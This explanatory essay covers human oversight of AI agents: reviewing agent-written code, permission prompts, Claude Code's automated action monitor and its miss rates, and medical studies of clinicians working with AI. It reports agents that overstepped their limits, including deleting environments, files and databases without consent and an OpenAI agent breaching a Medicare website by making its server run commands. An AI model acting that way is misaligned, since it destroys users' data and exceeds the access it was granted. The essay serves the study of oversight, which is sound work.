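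Overall merge rates can mislead, however, because agents and people contribute to different mixes of projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Within the same project, agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed had a merge rate 4 percentage points lower than people's, although their overall rate was higher, at 87.4 percent against 78.9 percent. They evidently did more of their work in projects that merge nearly everything. For openly labelled agents, the merge rate within the same project was 10.4 points lower than people's. Reviewers may distrust the label, or people who label their agents may use them differently. Agents also submitted longer changes, with a median of around 250 to 300 lines against 71 for people.

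*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests within the same projects and finds that the gap in merge rates between agents and people arises at approval. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of agents' pull requests and 53 percent of people's. Of those approved, 95 and 96 percent, respectively, were merged. In one project, crewAI, third parties approved 31 of 283 pull requests from agents and 205 of 284 from people. Of the human pull requests that nobody else approved, 61 percent were still merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12 percent for agents. Agents' lower merge rate is therefore partly due to who has permission to merge.

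Acceptance also depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects accepted 84 percent of agents' routine chores and 82 percent of their documentation, but only 66 percent of new features and 55 percent of attempts to make software faster. Acceptance rates for individual products vary between samples. GitHub Copilot's was 68 percent in that analysis and 45 percent in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Codex had the highest rate in the *Task-Level Evaluation*, while Claude had the highest in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026).

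A rejection also doesn't always mean that the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Ehsani and colleagues, who sorted rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the software no longer built or passed its tests. Only the last reason clearly indicates a fault in the code.

METR avoided much of this by asking maintainers to directly judge solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that counts a problem as solved when the project's tests pass. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the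 maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also had them judge human-written changes and used the results to adjust for inconsistency in their decisions. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job among the reasons for rejection.

So a project that relied on tests instead of human review would have merged a lot of code its maintainers did not want. Today's agents are considerably better than the ones tested, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tested agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. For that reason, METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

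### AI reviewers

Another way to clear the queue is to have AI review the code, which is already common in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects, of which about 13,000 had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59 percent of these, people alone reviewed 10 percent, and both took part in the rest. The human share may be higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to the agent, so part of the recorded human review was supervision.

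AI reviewers had a smaller role at the companies Chen and Stratton studied. Nearly 80 percent of the companies had used one by March 2026, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only 10.8 percent of pull requests.

Evidence that AI reviewers raise throughput comes mostly from single companies. Jellyfish reports that 18 of its engineers more than doubled their number of pull requests after turning on an AI reviewer. It acknowledges that keen adopters may have been more productive to begin with, and that more pull requests may not mean more useful work. AAIF's *Code is cheap, proof is the bottleneck* describes a team at A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for elderly relatives. The team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months, each reviewed by AI agents in ten stages, and merged 81 percent of them. Neither case compares AI reviewers with human ones, so it is unclear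 what the AI missed.

Output targets can add to the pressure to replace human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Woodruff warns that a company can shorten approval times by helping people understand changes faster or by having one model approve another's work, and that the two look the same on a dashboard.

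### Removable delay or useful check

If review time is mostly waiting, companies could gain a lot by shortening the wait. The junior engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes and got to them about once a week. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 58 percent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

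Woodruff nevertheless argues that the review bottleneck is an effective safeguard. Pull requests rose by more than a third at these firms, and reported bugs per developer did not change significantly. Reviewers also asked for more changes, whereas they would have asked for fewer if they had begun approving code without careful review. This is decent evidence, and the evidence from METR's maintainers supports the same conclusion. It is limited, as Woodruff concedes, because the number of bug reports in Jira is a poor measure of serious outages.

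Firms that pay to monitor their engineering may also be unusually careful. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in open-source projects and found the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider changes in software development. But developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more and wrote much longer descriptions of it.

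Worse drafts probably account for a good part of the extra review at companies, but not all of it. According to Woodruff, pull requests waited 60 percent longer for a reviewer, and reviewers then spent 59 percent longer on them. A company can cut the wait by letting more people approve changes, without anyone reading less carefully. Reviewers can spend less time reading only if the drafts improve, they have better tools or they skip something.

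Even the wait for review is hard to shorten quickly, because 83 percent of reviews at these firms came from someone who already knew the code. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can resolve such delays if they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, but reviewing a change often requires both. Finding out how many of the changes reviewers asked for would have mattered to users would require letting a random share of agents' pull requests skip human review, which none of these studies did.

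## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Code review comes after an agent has finished. If the agent deleted files or changed a live database, rejecting its pull request will not undo those actions. An approval-gated agent stops and asks for approval before taking them. This takes little effort when only one payment needs approval, as in the refund example, but a coding agent may need to run hundreds of commands in an afternoon.

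### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to clear out old test orders. The agent proposes a command that deletes every order more than a year old, and the developer can allow or refuse it. The developer can see that the command deletes orders and can compare it with the request. But the command may not show whether it will run on the test database or the one with real customers' orders. If the agent has put the deletion in a script, the approval prompt may show only the script's name.

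Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. An approval prompt showing the job's number would have helped only a user who knew their own job's number.

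### What an automated check does instead

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. It does not check file reads or searches, or edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later. It checks nearly everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds these so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to make a bad decision. The model also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, so it can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

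The model first screens each action quickly, erring toward blocking, and applies slower reasoning only to the actions it flags. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model checks what the script does. It treats anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised, so a request to clean up branches, which are parallel versions of a project, does not permit deleting a batch of them. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

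In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as permission.

Seventeen percent of 52 is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so it omits any that nobody noticed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for a user who carefully reads every prompt.

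### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

This kind of supervision therefore depends heavily on how carefully people read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

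The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many commands each caught that the other missed, which is enough to calculate the full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than with auto mode alone. The testers would have been a poor backup for auto mode, because they refused only 5 percent of the 116 commands it let through.

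Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like the loss of vigilance Bainbridge described. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been clicking faster from the start.

The experiment measured only the detection rate, and a check that refused every action would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent false alarm rate suggests that auto mode does not refuse actions indiscriminately, but that figure comes from a separate, earlier test.

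The setting was also artificial, because the code did not belong to the testers and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer responsible for a company's live database would probably refuse more than one in seven dangerous commands. The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, but they didn't know that the prompts mattered.

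Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and used the study to justify making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. The article describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to be easy for the automated check to catch. Still, neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that auto mode beats an inattentive reviewer, but it provides almost no evidence about how auto mode compares with an attentive one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or staff rely on.

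### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's other figures come from ordinary use, where users chose their own settings, so differences between the modes may reflect who uses each mode and for which tasks.

Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the rate alone cannot show that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of commands.

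By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, although part of the difference may arise because each plan contains many steps. A user who objects to 3 percent of steps, and rejects any plan containing such a step, would reject about 39 percent of 16-step plans. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they think it is dangerous.

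Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the setting that skips nearly all checks, and auto mode would give those users more protection. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The automated check has blocked something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

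Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using data from customers who had agreed to this. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

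These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because a blocked command triggers a flag, the percentage will be lower even if the agents do just as much damage. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and people may have avoided it for their riskiest work. The figures are consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing without it.

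The evidence on throughput has the same weakness. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who use it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of that difference probably existed beforehand, because developers who already relied heavily on agents had the most reason to turn it on. As the company data on code review showed, extra pull requests also lead to a much smaller increase in finished software.

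### Checking the plan or checking each step

If people look harder at plans than at single commands, approving the plan might seem better than approving each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 online participants. Each participant did six simulated errands with an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action.

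The researchers randomly varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it, and whether the agent carried out the plan by itself or let them approve or correct each action. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

| Errand and original plan | Agent alone | Step checks | Plan edits | Both |
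|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment, flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking, flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting, sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking, sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan, sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but they combine opposite effects. The currency task required two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. Each step produced only one action, so the agent always left out one exchange. Participants who checked steps could not add the missing exchange. Those who edited the plan could split the step in two, though few ended up with a correct result.

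The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, which editing the plan could not prevent. Checking each step raised the success rate from 6 to only 23 percent, so most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

Editing also made good plans worse. The researchers rated all three sound plans five out of five, and the average rating of each fell once participants could edit. Some decline is unsurprising because a perfect plan can't improve, but in the alarm errand it was large enough to significantly reduce the share of correct results. One of the flawed plans, for the TV repair, also got worse.

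Most participants intervened instead of approving by reflex, which Anthropic suspects its users of doing. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could check steps intervened at least once. But they had trouble knowing what to change. Among participants who could not edit plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each of the three flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request.

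The extra involvement also made the work more demanding and the participants less confident. Those who checked both plans and steps took so much longer that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected 30.

The participants were doing invented errands in an unfamiliar program, and a developer who knows the project should judge a plan better. The currency failure also depended on the rule of one action per step, which many agents do not have. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason not to treat the two checkpoints as substitutes, because the plan shows whether a step is missing, while a wrong choice within a step shows only when the agent makes it.

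### Checkpoints in four incidents

Reports of real damage can show which checkpoint was missing or failed, but not how often approval prompts work, because a command that someone refuses causes no outage and rarely makes the news.

In mid-December 2025, a service that helps customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages in which engineers let an AI agent work without intervening.

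Amazon calls the December outage a user error caused by misconfigured access settings, and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denies that there was a second AWS outage. The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, since an agent can delete something only if its permissions allow it.

Kiro's documentation describes confirmation prompts and warns users not to switch them off in production. Amazon later required peer review for production access, which suggests the missing step was approval by a second person, who would have had less reason than the engineer to accept the change without checking it.

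After OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several developers said in July that it had also deleted files and entire databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary. OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand, but a general warning doesn't stop a particular deletion. If the developers' accounts are right, no one approved the deletions themselves.

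A person was present and made the mistake at Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the Financial Times found that someone had removed the reference before a meeting about the problem.

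Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. In the one that did involve AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The tool was only assisting, and the engineer could check its advice before acting on it, but evidently did not know that the advice was out of date.

Reports disagree about what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies having this requirement, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Amazon could have added checks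 to its most important systems without a special rule for AI, which would fit both the leaked document and the denial.

As far as the published record shows, no one approved the actions of the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent turned to a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the site's server carry out its instructions, and it read internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

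In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation. Its security team reviewed billions of such runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. Checking one billion runs at a minute each would take more than 8,000 people working full time for a year. People could never have approved work on that scale, so the protection would have had to come from limits on what the agent could reach or from an automated check.

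OpenAI was also slow to notify the agency responsible. It waited until 10 September to send an email, used an address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September, more than three months after the breach.

In another case, OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings before its models breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

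## Reviewing finished work, from code to diagnoses

People who review finished work usually have more time than people who answer an agent's prompts, but they have to judge a program, answer or diagnosis that someone else produced and that tends to look complete.

Reviewers correct some of an AI system's wrong answers and overrule some of its right ones. Most studies of oversight measure only the corrections. But when the AI is usually right, reviewers have many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

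Suppose the shop's agent decides 1,000 refund requests and gets 950 right. A manager reviews them all, corrects 60 percent of the wrong decisions and overturns 4 percent of the right ones. The manager fixes 30 wrong decisions but makes 38 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 95 percent to 94.2 percent. With a weaker agent that gets 800 right, the same manager would fix 120 decisions and make 32 wrong, and accuracy would rise from 80 percent to 88.8 percent.

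More generally, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and overrules a share *d* of its right ones, accuracy after review is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*.

Review therefore raises accuracy only if *c*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the agent is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If the agent is right 80 percent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than four times as likely. The formula counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong $5,000 refund matters more than a wrong $80 one.

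### Silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people correct an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Each of the 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python programming, used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it made an obvious mistake that caused the automatic checks to fail. In the last two, its code contained a *silent defect*, a mistake the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

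One task was to add up each member's charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the total would not have been zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They readily found the visible failures, because the checks failed and a comment explained what was wrong, but the paper gives no rate for these. It also doesn't report how often participants broke correct code, so it measures the benefit of review but not the harm.

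Participants' biggest difficulty was working out what to test. Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, such as by running the code again or asking the agent to look it over, but in only 40 did they examine a risk that followed from the task's requirements. These targeted checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. Participants understood the evidence in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

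Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

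The type of defect mattered even more. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The 39 percent figure therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Real agents also make fewer mistakes on tasks this small, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing was at stake.

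Participants' success rate rose from 28 to 51 percent in the second half, after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. This suggests that reviewers benefit from learning what they missed, though practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of seeing an agent fail may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

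### Showing reviewers where to look

If reviewers check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and lists every step it takes.

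In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for children and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but participants' comments suggest a reason for the gap. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

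For the final study, the researchers combined the list with the full record of steps and added links to the evidence. With this new display, participants' accuracy in judging whether answers were right rose from 73 to 77 percent, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. The paper's averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from two right answers that they had rejected with the old one.

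With the new display, participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The list may have contributed to this, because it showed a green tick when the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong. The study found no sign that the display improved error detection, though it had too few participants to rule out a moderate improvement.

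### Synergy and augmentation

Both of these experiments compare people's answers with the right answer. To find out whether a reviewer is worth having, an organisation also needs to know how the AI would have done without one. Researchers call it *augmentation* when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and *synergy* when they do better than either could alone. Augmentation may be enough for a company deciding whether to give its staff an assistant, but it is no reason to keep a reviewer if the AI does even better alone.

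A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that would be 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

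The result depended on the type of task. The combination scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better performer when people chose among fixed options, and 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could easily be due to chance, as there were only 34 such results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

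It mattered more whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the better performer when people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people who saw the AI's answers. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The pattern also makes sense because a stronger AI leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly change.

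Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In their October 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. In the update, unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, but neither result shows whether explanations affect those gains.

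The comparison with the better performer is slightly too strict, because an experimenter can pick the winner after seeing both scores, which favours whichever side got lucky. An organisation has to choose in advance. Also, many participants were volunteers with little expertise. There is a test with professionals in medicine.

### Doctors with chatbots

Many studies examine language models in medicine, but few make the necessary comparison between clinicians working with and without one. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for such comparisons up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified.

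The best-known study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is a randomised trial from late 2023. It gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases from real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

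This does not quite show that physicians made GPT-4's answers worse, because they did not start with its answers. They chose what to ask it, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the instructions for GPT-4 alone. In the follow-up trial *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the physician and a customised GPT-4 each made an assessment, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians did clearly better with this more structured process than with ordinary sources, but no better than the model alone.

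| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The follow-up is evidence that much of the first trial's disappointing result came from poor use of the chatbot. Other trials are also more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about treating patients, and those with GPT-4 scored more than six percentage points higher. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model did better than both students alone and the model alone, a rare case of synergy, even though students should have had less to add than a specialist.

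Specialists may gain little from AI even when it performs well. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of this improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

Wang and colleagues' pooled results are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Two studies together showed a gain of about five percentage points in diagnosis and treatment scores, and three showed no overall time savings. AI improved the quality of medical notes, but 26 to 36 percent of them still contained factual errors or similar inaccuracies. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always help.

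Most of these trials used written cases, which suit language models because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. The trials also used old models. Today's are considerably stronger and would probably do better alone on the same cases, but physicians would not necessarily gain more from using them.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Radiologists often see an AI's assessment while making their own, so a wrong suggestion can mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

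The size of the drop shows that even experts can be poor at catching an AI's errors when they see its answer first. The drop alone does not show that AI makes radiologists worse overall, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

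Breast screening programmes have used AI differently, to decide how many radiologists read each scan. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI first scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest score and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

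In the trial results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, while radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, after radiologists have cleared a scan. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

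This is much stronger evidence than an experiment with written cases, because it comes from ordinary screening and includes what happened to the women. It supports using fewer reviewers but not removing them all, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. The arrangement is like the shop's rule that only refunds above $500 need approval, but it uses a risk score instead of a dollar amount.

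### Consultations with a physician's review

AI systems can also conduct the patient interview on which a diagnosis is based. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. This version questions patients but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician later edits the draft and decides whether to send the message or speak to the patient directly.

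Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case also went to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who worked under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know who had written each draft, and independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the edits.

The reviewers improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the diagnoses in 12 cases when an early-career physician had written the draft, and in ten when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had. So reviewers helped more often when the drafts were weaker, as expected from the arithmetic. Editing did less harm to treatment plans than to diagnoses. Reviewers also removed invented details and added warnings to seek more urgent care, changes that a diagnosis score does not measure.

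Reviewing a case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full consultation by text, though the time for a full consultation came from an earlier study. The AI covered only 64 percent of the warning signs that examiners considered important. The clinicians covered even fewer, but they were working under unfamiliar rules that probably made them look worse than they are. If nobody asked the patient about a warning sign, the reviewer can only find out by contacting the patient, which uses up the time saved.

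*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic instead of actors. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinician who saw them received the transcript and a summary. During each chat, another physician watched by video link, ready to stop it if a patient was in danger or distress, but none had to. With only 100 patients, the true rate of such emergencies could be as high as about 3 percent. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

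AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. That diagnosis came from the patient's record eight weeks later, so AMIE's list may have influenced it through the clinician who read the transcript. Independent raters found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinicians', but considered the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and better value for money. The study had no comparison group without AMIE. This form of supervision also saved no physician time, because a physician watched the whole chat. That was a sensible precaution for a first trial, but a clinic that wanted to save time would need something like the later review that Vedadi and colleagues tested.

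### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and authorised an AI system to renew prescriptions by itself, in a programme that began in January 2026. It covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system, made by Doctronic, questions the patient and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. State and federal laws do not normally allow this, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

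Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the first 250 prescription renewals in each category of medication before the AI in Utah's programme can handle that category alone. When the first five months of results came out in May, doctors were still reviewing the AI's recommendations, as Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle acknowledged in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The evidence therefore does not yet support accounts that describe the AI as renewing prescriptions without a doctor.

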